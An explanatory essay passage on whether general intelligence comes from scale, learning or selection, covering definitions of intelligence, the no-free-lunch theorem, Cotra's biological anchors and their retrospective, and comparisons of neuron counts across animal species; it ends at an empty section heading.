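The computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to one's environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Insufficient resources means the system has limited memory and computing power and must respond in time, and insufficient knowledge means it may face tasks that nobody prepared it for. A program that looked up every chess move in a complete table would play perfectly, but Wang would not call it intelligent. This definition favours the lifetime strand before any evidence is considered, because under it a system that has stopped adapting is no longer intelligent, however much it can do.

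François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. (The ARC-AGI puzzles grew out of this definition.) A simplified version of his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty term gives more credit for tasks that differ from what the system has practised. The denominator counts only knowledge and experience relevant to the task. Suppose two learners reach a skill of 1 on a task of difficulty 0.5. One begins with 30 units of knowledge and needs 20 of experience, so its score is 0.5 ÷ 50 = 0.01. The other begins with none and needs 5,000 of experience, so it scores 0.0001. The units are invented, and measuring the real quantities is very hard because Chollet defines them through the lengths of shortest programs.

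Chollet's formula also addresses the objection that evolution gave children a head start, because it counts inherited knowledge against a learner just as it counts training data. If the faster learner had inherited 4,980 units of knowledge instead of 30, the two scores would be equal. The formula therefore favours learning efficiently over training on more data, but it gives no special credit to selection. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency, though it accepts that efficiency is one sign of it. This seems fair, since we would hesitate to call a doctor less intelligent because she had studied for longer.

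In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, regardless of how a system acquired that ability. Their measure adds up the reward an agent can expect in every computable environment, weighting each by 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. The measure grew out of Hutter's work on AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff's predictor with planning and that no computer could run exactly.

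*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to giving simple environments more weight, which Legg and Hutter justify by Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits. But without some such weighting, the sum over infinitely many environments would not generally be finite.

A language model with frozen parameters might do every desk job as well as people do but forget each new task when the conversation ends. By Wang's definition, it would be highly skilled but adapt only within a conversation. Chollet's formula would probably give it a low score because it needed a vast amount of text to acquire its skills. Legg and Hutter would score it on the rewards it could earn, however it was trained. Employers would care mainly about its work. These definitions affect what we call such a model, but they can't establish whether more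 training could produce one.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem is often used as an argument against any kind of general intelligence. Loosely, the theorem is that no learning algorithm does better than another on average if any function could have produced the data. For example, if four inputs each have the answer 0 or 1, there are 16 ways to assign the answers. After a learner has seen three answers, two of the 16 remain, and they differ on the fourth. If both are equally likely, any guess has a 50% chance of being right, no matter how clever the learner is.

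Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) use the theorem against the concept of AGI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that no system with finite resources can be good at everything computable, and that a definition limited to what people can do isn't general. People seem general to themselves only because they cannot see their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is a great chess player by human standards, but an ordinary computer can play much better.

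They want to replace the goal of AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could learn to exceed people at any task people do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of each, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

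That is true, but it matters less than it sounds, because the theorem gives equal weight to every possible function, and almost all of them have no pattern. In the real world, objects persist, nearby places tend to resemble each other, and the same physical laws hold everywhere. A learner that expects such regularities will do worse in patternless worlds, but it doesn't have to work in them. Delétang and colleagues showed the difference with a control test. Chinchilla compressed text, images and speech but made random data slightly larger.

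The theorem establishes that every learner needs some built-in preference for certain explanations over others, called an inductive bias. It doesn't determine how many useful problems one set of preferences can cover, or whether those preferences should come from researchers, training data or selection.

The argument for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence depends on the same reply. No system learns faster than any other when averaged over all possible tasks, so Goldfeder and colleagues count only useful tasks, though they don't define "useful". Defining AGI by the tasks people do restricts the tasks in a similar way, and the remaining objection to that definition is mostly about the word "general".

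Their argument from limited resources is better. A system that spends all its capacity on predicting protein structures will probably beat an equally large one that also has to fold laundry. But a much larger system might do both well enough. They also accept Sutton's bitter lesson. They make adaptation the goal, but favour pursuing it through self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting some parts of its data from others. Next-word prediction is the best-known example, though they would rather have systems predict abstract states of the world. So one can define intelligence by adaptation and still expect to achieve it largely through prediction.

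### How much information each process can take in

Another theoretical argument for pretraining is that it supplies far more information than selection or reward does. The physicist David MacKay worked out limits on how much information selection can supply in his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, fitness is the number of correct bits, and the fitter half of the offspring survive each generation. With mutation alone, the population gains at most about 1 bit per generation. With sexual reproduction, it can gain on the order of √G bits, because offspring can combine good variants from different ancestors. For a genome of 100 million bits, that is about 10,000 bits per generation.

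In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, one attempt gives at most 1 bit of information, and gives that much only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, an attempt gives about 0.08 bits on average, because nearly every result is a predictable failure.

Text provides much more. Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, or about 0.66 bits per character. A token, the word or piece of a word that a model predicts, is roughly four characters long, so each one carries about 2.7 bits of information that the model did not predict.

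| Process | Unit of learning | Approximate information |
|---|---|---|
| Selection with mutation only | One generation | At most 1 bit |
| Selection with sexual reproduction, 100-million-bit genome | One generation | Up to 10,000 bits |
| Pass-or-fail RL, 50% success | One attempt | 1 bit |
| Pass-or-fail RL, 1% success | One attempt | 0.08 bits |
| Predicting text | 10,000 tokens | 27,000 bits |

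An RL attempt can easily run to 10,000 tokens, so the difference is very large. This helps explain why developers pretrain a model first and use RL afterwards, when the model succeeds often enough to learn from the results.

But these figures are upper limits on the information available, not measurements of how much a system learns. Many of the unforeseen bits in a text come from accidental details, such as a stranger's surname or a choice between two synonyms, and learning them does not make a model more capable. The single bit at the end of an RL attempt shows whether the model's own plan worked, which may not be recorded in any existing text. Some bits can also have much larger effects than others. For example, a small genetic change that improves how an animal learns can affect everything it learns afterwards.

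The comparison also applies only to learning from sparse rewards. The agents Sutton wants would receive a constant stream of sensory data and could learn by predicting it, so they could take in information at least as fast as a language model does. The argument is therefore much stronger against evolving an AI from nothing, or training one on rewards alone, than against continued learning from experience.

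### From possible to practical

Results about what a process can do in principle are little help in estimating the resources it would need. The universal approximation theorems, for example, show that a large enough neural network can represent essentially any function, but not that training will find the right parameters or that anyone has the right data. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, points out that in practice networks need far more parameters than it takes to represent the function, because gradient descent needs the extra freedom to find a good solution.

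An even simpler method would be to try every computer program in order of length. If some 1,000-bit program were generally intelligent and we could recognise it, this search would eventually find it. But there are about 10^301 programs of that length, and only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. So a method can be proven to reach intelligence and still be useless in practice.

Likewise, evolution could be a proven route to intelligence and still require far more computation than training a larger network.

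## Estimates from evolutionary history

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence, and several authors have used its history to judge how hard AGI will be. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the problem to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers made the argument more formal in 2010. He argued that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

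Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) separates two versions of the evolutionary argument. The argument from problem difficulty is that evolution, a blind process, found a design for intelligence, so such designs can't be too hard to find, and engineers will probably find one by some method. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that fast enough computers could repeat natural selection and get similar results.

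The argument from problem difficulty favours neither hypothesis, since an engineer could accept it and keep scaling up language models. It also depends on an assumption about how good engineers are at finding designs, which evolutionary history can't establish. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is closer to the selection hypothesis. According to it, selection is sufficient to produce general intelligence, and we will soon have enough computing power to run the process.

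Both arguments assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce us. Our existence seems to show this, but it doesn't.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that evolution produced intelligence there, whether intelligence is easy to evolve and arises on most planets with life, or is so hard that it arises on only one in 10^1000. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only worlds with observers are observed.

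Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it, and Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms and are asked how the coin landed.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all observers who actually exist (strictly, all those in some chosen class, such as humans). Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so finding yourself in one of those rooms favours heads by 100 to 1. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so its odds increase a hundredfold, which cancels the evidence from your room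 number and leaves heads and tails equally likely.

The two assumptions lead to very different conclusions about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Under self-sampling, our existence is no evidence either way, because all observers come from planets where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or hard. Under self-indication, our existence favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10^1000, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains about that many times as many planets with observers like us. Even if all the other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as likely as easy evolution, someone who accepts self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was not hard.

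That is a lot to conclude from one's own existence. Self-indication also implies that the universe certainly contains infinitely many observers like us, provided we initially gave this a probability above zero. People who accept such consequences can regard the evolutionary argument as safe from the selection effect, but everyone else needs evidence from biology.

### What octopuses and timing can show

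Self-sampling still lets us learn from traits that our own existence did not require. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Our evolution did not depend on echolocation, so finding it in bats on Earth favours the second possibility by 100 to 1.

The same reasoning applies to animal intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. This convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop similar abilities, is good evidence that evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system did not take extraordinary luck.

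It is weaker evidence about human-level intelligence. Shulman gives three readings of it in his slides. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, or there may be a hard step between crows or chimps and people. Or the wormlike ancestor may have happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend, and we find ourselves among its descendants because other designs didn't lead to human-level intelligence. This last reading resembles the scale hypothesis, because in it evolution found an architecture that scales by luck, and much of the later gain in intelligence came from growth.

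The absence of a second human-level species is weaker evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve than it may seem. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the first species to reach that level may usually prevent another from doing so, by taking over its niche or driving its competitors extinct.

The physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of human evolution to argue that intelligence is rare. Humans took about 4 billion years to evolve on a planet that might support life for a few billion more. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we would probably have found ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually took far longer, most planets would never produce it, and the few that did would have to do so within the available time, as Earth did. There is no reason to expect the typical time to match the lifetime of a star, so Carter concluded that the typical time is probably much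 longer.

The timing also limits how many improbable events there could have been. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to someone who has an hour to open a series of locks by trial and error. We hear only about the attempts that succeed. In those attempts, a lock that normally takes a million years opens about as quickly as one that normally takes ten hours, so the opening times don't show how hard each lock was. But if there were many hard locks, the last one would usually open close to the deadline.

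Humans appeared roughly 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period, if the planet has about 1.1 billion years left. In the simplest model, the chance that *n* hard steps all finish that early, given that they finish at all, is 0.8^n. This is 21% for seven steps, about 1% for twenty, and about two in ten billion for a hundred. So there may have been a few hard steps of unknown difficulty, but not hundreds. The model also makes it unlikely that more than one of them occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This counts against theories in which human intelligence needed a long series of improbable changes after that split, although selection could have made many easier changes in that time.

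### How much computation evolution used

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also requires an estimate of the computation needed to repeat evolution. Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than animals, because scoring the candidates usually takes the most computation in an evolutionary algorithm, and here that means simulating their brains.

The estimate starts with 10^19 insects, each with the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24 neurons. Adding a factor of ten for other animals gives 10^25. To replay a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer must simulate those neurons a billion times faster than they ran in nature, which is 10^34 neuron-seconds of activity every second.

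The total then depends on how much detail each neuron needs. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP for each second of activity. Models that treat groups of neurons together could need up to a thousand times less, or about 1 FLOP, while the most detailed ones take around 10^10. Multiplying these by 10^34 gives a range of 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP per second. The paper gives the range as 10^31 to 10^44, but the correct low end seems to be 10^34, because 10^31 would require a thousandth of a FLOP per second for each neuron, which is less than any model in the paper uses.

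This correction strengthens the paper's conclusion. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16 FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century of growth at that rate would bring the supercomputer's speed to 10^31 FLOP per second, which matches the low end of the printed estimate but is only a thousandth of the corrected low end.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reached a total by a different route. Nematodes are tiny worms, and about 10^21 of them are alive at any time. Each has a nervous system that performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second. She assumed that our average ancestor was about that simple and lived in a population of about that size, because large brains are recent. Nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds. The calculation is:

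10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so a year-long run at 10^34 FLOP per second takes 3 × 10^41 FLOP in total, which is very close to the earlier estimate. Both estimates amount to 10^25 FLOP per second for all the nervous systems on Earth, though one counts insects and the other counts worms. However, they agree only at the low end of the range. Shulman and Bostrom's total would be ten billion times higher with the most detailed neuron models.

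### Six biological anchors

Cotra used 10^41 FLOP as one of six biological anchors, which are estimates, based on biological quantities, of the compute needed for transformative AI. She defined this as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It is not quite the same as AGI, since a system could transform the economy without matching people at everything. All the estimates assume 2020 algorithms.

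The lifetime anchor starts from the computation one person's brain does in about 32 years, which is 10^24 FLOP (10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds). Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because artificial networks needed much more experience than people. GPT-3's training text would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft, practised for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. She then gave less probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, since none of them had built transformative AI, which moved the median to about 10^28 FLOP.

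Three neural-network anchors start from a network that does about ten times as much computation as a brain, or 10^16 FLOP for each second's worth of human experience. From the design of existing networks, she estimated that it would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, and a scaling law then gave the number of training examples. What separates the three is the horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, the horizon may be about a second. For learning a profession, it could be years. With a horizon of one year, or 3 × 10^7 seconds, and about one example per parameter, the calculation is:

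10^16 × (3 × 10^7) × (3 × 10^14) ≈ 10^38 FLOP

The genome anchor also assumes a horizon of years, but sets the network's parameter count to the number of bytes in the human genome, 7.5 × 10^8. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact instructions for growing a brain, rather than through all possible brains. With a horizon of about five years and one example per parameter, this gives about 10^33 FLOP, close to Cotra's median of 3 × 10^33. She doubted that researchers could quickly design anything so compact.

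For comparison, the largest known training run in July 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Many developers do not publish their compute, so newer models may have used more. The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI inferred the figure for Claude 3 Opus, for example, from benchmark scores.

| Anchor | View it represents in the dispute | Median FLOP | Weight | Multiple of Grok 4's compute |
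|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A machine can learn almost as efficiently as a child | 10^28 | 5% | 20 |
| Short horizon (seconds to minutes) | Prediction is enough if the network is large | 10^31 | 20% | 20,000 |
| Genome | What selection discovered is small, and engineers can search for it efficiently | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 6 million |
| Medium horizon (minutes to days) | A large network also needs practice at longer tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 60 million |
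| Long horizon (up to decades) | A large network must practise learning over months or years | 10^38 | 15% | 200 billion |
| Evolution | There is no shortcut past natural selection | 10^41 | 10% | 200 trillion |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

The short-horizon anchor rests almost entirely on the scale hypothesis. The long-horizon anchor departs partly from that hypothesis, because it assumes that evolution selected people for the ability to learn difficult skills over years and that a network must practise such learning directly. It is still compatible with scale, since gradient descent does the training and all the practice could take place before release. A supporter of the lifetime strand would expect the learning to continue after release.

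These views lead to very different estimates. In one of Cotra's examples, a fixed share of the training data goes to one-second tasks, the same share of what is left goes to ten-second tasks, and so on up to about 32 years. An 80% share gives an average horizon of 15 minutes, while a 20% share gives 4.4 years and requires about 150,000 times as much training compute. The compute needed therefore depends mainly on how well skills learned on short tasks transfer to long ones, which we can't learn from biology.

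Grok 4's training used about 500 times the lifetime anchor's original estimate of 10^24 FLOP without producing AGI. This is evidence that current training is much less efficient than a human childhood, though some of the difference may come from the head start children inherit.

### Evolution's waste and other objections

Cotra treated the evolution anchor as something close to an upper limit, because natural selection was not directed at intelligence and most of it did not help produce it. The number of worms in the soil depends on the food supply, not on how many worms a search for intelligence needs. Whether an animal survives also depends heavily on luck. Shulman and Bostrom add that evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and that much of its selection acts on contests between immune systems and parasites. Short lives also reduce the value of learning. An engineer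 could avoid many of these inefficiencies by testing candidates directly on reasoning.

They could not estimate the saving and suggested that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). These savings would reduce 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16. The first is far beyond present computers, and the second equals the short-horizon anchor. A laptop could perform the third in a few hours, so if it were right, somebody would probably have evolved an AGI already. The range is so wide that we can't use the evolution anchor to determine whether artificial selection would take more compute than scaling.

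Cotra had better evidence that engineers can improve on evolution. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP, which by her estimate is what all the nervous systems on Earth perform in a hundredth of a second. If training were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Grok 4's training equals about 50 seconds of evolution by the same measure. The comparison overstates how efficient that training was, because Grok 4 learned from human text. This advantage is much smaller for AlphaStar's skill at moving units around a map.

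Other critics think 10^41 FLOP is too low because it covers only brains. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, points out that neurons respond to an environment, so a simulation of evolution must include the environment too, just as a program that learns Go needs a board. The extra compute depends on how realistic the environment has to be. The video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, so running it for 10^16 seconds would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. Simulating a whole planet in detail could take vastly more.

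Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected these objections and their sizes:

| Objection | Effect on the estimate of 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Include a simple simulated environment | Adds between 5 × 10^27 and at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Simulate every molecule on Earth | Raises it to 10^60 |
| Allow for Earth having been lucky | Raises it to as much as 10^47 |
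| Convert sunlight into computation at the physical limit of efficiency | Raises it to 10^45 |
| Convert sunlight at the efficiency of a human brain or body | Lowers it to 6 × 10^40 or 2 × 10^40 |
| Allow for evolution's inefficiency | Lowers it by an unknown amount |

The molecular figure is not a serious estimate of what an engineer would need, because nobody thinks intelligence depends on the position of every water molecule in the sea. The figure for luck follows from the observation selection effect. If only one in a million Earth-like planets produces intelligence, a programmer might have to repeat evolution a million times to get it once.

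The sunlight estimates are meant to avoid counting animals. Evolution on Earth ran on energy from the sun, so the energy available limits how much computation could have taken place. Ege Erdil, who proposed the method, converted energy into computation at the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of a human brain or body, arguing that most living things process information less efficiently than humans do.

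Ahuja and Schmidt's results are close to Cotra's figure, but they are hard to reproduce. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or about 2 × 10^33 joules over 10^16 seconds. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. That sunlight would therefore provide about 10^47 FLOP, more than a million times their higher figure. Very little sunlight ends up powering a nervous system, so it is reasonable to count only a small fraction, but the answer then depends on the fraction chosen. Ahuja and Schmidt posted the work as a draft that they had not fully checked, and it gives little independent support to Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP.

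### What happened to the forecast

Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of how much compute developers could afford. The result, in Epoch AI's summary, was about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a 47% chance before 2050. In 2026 Scott Alexander looked back at this forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concluded that its central date was about twenty years too late. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's figure is 10^41.)

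The forecasts of spending and chip prices held up fairly well. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers get the same result with less compute. Cotra expected methods to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the later estimate that Alexander uses is 3 times. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, halved every 16 months. That means efficiency rose about 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise for it directly. But later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

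The error compounds quickly. Alexander compares expected growth of 3.6 times a year in effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) with an actual rate of 10.7 times. He estimates that AI had about twelve orders of magnitude to cover from GPT-3, which would take about 22 years at the expected rate and about 12 at the actual rate. The difference of about ten years is close to what John Crox found when he put the newer numbers into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, which moved its median date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

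The anchors mattered less, because the high and low ones roughly cancelled out. Alexander thinks the medium horizon is the most plausible, and using it alone would hardly have changed the forecast. He rules out the shortest horizon because models can already complete tasks that take people seconds, and are still not AGI. He seems to confuse the length of the tasks a finished model can do with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training. If a model trained mostly on next-word prediction can do hours of work, short-horizon training transfers well, which is some evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

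It is also unclear whether developers have used enough compute to test that anchor. If methods became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP were equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. The short-horizon median is still about a hundred times higher.

Alexander says Cotra was right about the scaling hypothesis, since AI has improved largely through more compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had objected that some new paradigm would make such calculations irrelevant, but Alexander finds no such shift by 2026. The closest was in 2024, when models began to use much more computation while working out an answer, and the length of the tasks they could complete started to grow faster.

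This record supports the claim that scaling has been the fastest route so far. It gives weaker support to the claim that scale is sufficient, because the forecast was wrong mainly about how quickly effective compute would grow, not about how much AGI would need. Algorithmic progress includes any change of method that saves compute, such as a better way of predicting text or of learning from trial and error, so a threefold yearly improvement could come partly from the ingredients that supporters of adaptation say are missing.

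## Comparisons between animal species

The largest mammal brains are about 100,000 times as heavy as the smallest, so comparing species is a little like comparing AI models of different sizes. The animals with the biggest brains don't seem to be the most intelligent, as we would expect them to be if intelligence came mainly from scale. An elephant's brain weighs three times as much as a person's, and cows and horses have brains four or five times as heavy as a macaque's.

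### Neurons rather than kilograms

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the number of neurons is a better measure of a brain's scale than its mass. To count neurons, her laboratory grinds brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, floating in a uniform liquid. Researchers then count the nuclei in a few drops, use a stain to find what share belongs to neurons, and multiply to estimate the total number of neurons in the tissue.

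Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, found that brain weight rises faster with the number of neurons in rodents than in primates. Rodent neurons get larger as they become more numerous, so a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as heavy. At that rate, a rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain would weigh 35 kilograms. Primate neurons stay about the same size, so a primate brain with ten times as many is only 11 times as heavy. A capybara, a giant rodent, has 1.6 billion neurons in a 75-gram brain, while a capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion in a 52-gram brain.

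The primate rule predicts 93 billion neurons for a brain of 1.5 kilograms, and people have about 86 billion. Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and that its advantage probably comes largely from having the most neurons of any primate. This is the best biological evidence for the scale hypothesis, because it suggests that selection could get from monkeys to people mostly by adding more neurons of the same kind.

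But the fit is worst in the cerebral cortex, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning, where the rule predicts 25 billion neurons and people have 16 billion. People have only about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, a far smaller increase than from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability could grow exponentially with the number of neurons, or jump at some threshold, because neurons work in combination. That is possible, but counting neurons can't test it. Children also spend much longer learning than young chimpanzees do, so humans have more training as well as more neurons.

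### The dispute over whales

Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that ten long-finned pilot whales had an average of 37.2 billion cortical neurons, almost twice as many as people by the same method. If that is right, the number of cortical neurons can't explain why people are cleverer than whales.

Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators think such estimates are far too high. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, found 3.2 billion cortical neurons in a species for which an earlier study had estimated 12.8 billion. They predict about 3 billion for the short-finned pilot whale, a close relative of the species that Mortensen and colleagues studied. Their comparison includes these counts:

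| Species | Brain mass | Cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion |
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion |
| Giraffe | 700 g | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion |
| Baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion |

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the older method, in which researchers count the neurons inside small frames on thin slices of brain. The pilot whale team counted only about 200 neurons per animal. But a sample of 200 has a random error of only about 7%, and the estimates for the ten whales ranged from 29 to 46 billion. So small samples alone can't explain the difference between 3 billion and 37 billion, and something must also have biased the count upwards.

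The recount has weaknesses too. It covers half the brain of one minke whale, and the figure for pilot whales is a prediction. It also depends on how reliably the stain marks neurons. If the stain missed 10 billion neurons in the minke whale's cortex, the error would be hard to notice, because they would make up less than a tenth of the 133 billion cells counted there as non-neuronal. The low figure still seems more likely to be right, because it agrees with counts from giraffes and other hoofed mammals, the whales' closest relatives on land.

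Even with the low figure, the theory depends on which neurons we count. An elephant has roughly 250 billion neurons in its whole brain, about three times the human total. For every neuron in its cortex, it has about 45 in its cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues have suggested that the extra neurons control the trunk. This is plausible, but it means that adding neurons increases general intelligence only if they are in the right place.

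Neurons also differ in what they can do, but counting them gives a minke whale's neuron the same weight as a monkey's. Minke whale neurons have shorter branches and fewer connection points than giraffe neurons, and they may use much of their energy to produce heat.

### Self-control in 36 species

The theory also needs a measure of intelligence that works across species. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes two tests that Evan MacLean and colleagues gave to 567 animals from 36 species in 2014. In one, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, watched someone move it, and had to avoid searching the old place. In the other, it learned to take food from the side of an opaque cylinder, then had to do the same with a transparent cylinder instead of grabbing at the food it could see.

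Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. The size of a species' social groups predicted little, which counts against the idea that the demands of social life produced this ability. Dietary variety was somewhat related to scores, as one would expect if selection for finding food had played a part.

A later analysis of the same data makes the result look less general. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) found that only monkeys and apes did better than chance when the food moved. Brain size predicted scores within that group but not among other mammals. However, only three bird species took that test, too few to say much about birds.

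Birds are a problem for the view that intelligence depends on brain size. According to *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, these three species match great apes at holding back a movement, despite having much smaller brains. But Chappell (2016) notes in *Bird brains* that brain size did predict performance among the birds.

Neuron counts explain some of this. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Kocourek et al., 2016) examined 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque, although the macaw's brain is the size of a walnut and the macaque's is the size of a lemon, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016).

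Neuron number seems to matter a good deal, but a threefold difference doesn't guarantee an advantage. Lewis (2016), in *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*, gives the highest count for the relevant part of a songbird's forebrain as 2.17 billion, about a third of the number in a chimpanzee's cortex. Ravens and chimpanzees may perform similarly on the cylinder test because it is too easy, since an animal only has to stop itself reaching forward. But *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results on a wider range of abilities.

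### Small-brained humans and the cost of large brains

Extinct human relatives provide another argument that intelligence does not depend on brain size alone. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of roughly 400 cubic centimetres, about as large as a chimpanzee's and less than a third as large as ours. Archaeologists have found stone tools with its remains. *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa around 300,000 years ago, had a brain only slightly larger. Some researchers claim that it buried its dead, but others dispute this.

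If these species regularly made tools that wild chimpanzees don't make, brain organisation probably mattered as well as brain size. But simple tools are weak evidence of humanlike intelligence, since a captive bonobo named Kanzi learned to strike sharp flakes from stones. Researchers also can't give reasoning tests to extinct species.

Living birds provide more direct evidence about wiring. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* describes a relay between the forebrain and the cerebellum that is enlarged in parrots but not in other birds. Parrots also have about 1.6 neurons in the forebrain for each one in the cerebellum, compared with about 1 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals. If a connection like the enlarged relay helps parrots handle objects or solve problems, counting neurons would not reveal its contribution.

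Large brains are rare partly because they need a lot of energy. The human brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. This is about 20 watts, or 400 kilocalories a day, even when there is no food. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that energy limits how many neurons other apes can have, and that our ancestors may have overcome this limit. Cooking is one possible explanation, because cooked food provides more energy for less chewing.

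Oxygen may impose a similar limit on whales. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* compares a killer whale with a beaked whale of similar body size, from a species that can dive more than 12 times as long. The two differ greatly in brain mass and neuron density, and the study proposes that having more neurons to supply with oxygen may shorten dives.

Selection will keep a brain small if these drawbacks would leave the animal with fewer offspring overall, even if extra neurons would make it cleverer. The rarity of big brains is therefore not evidence that size is useless. AI companies face a different limit, because they can buy far more energy than an ape could get from food.

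### Two ways to build a clever brain

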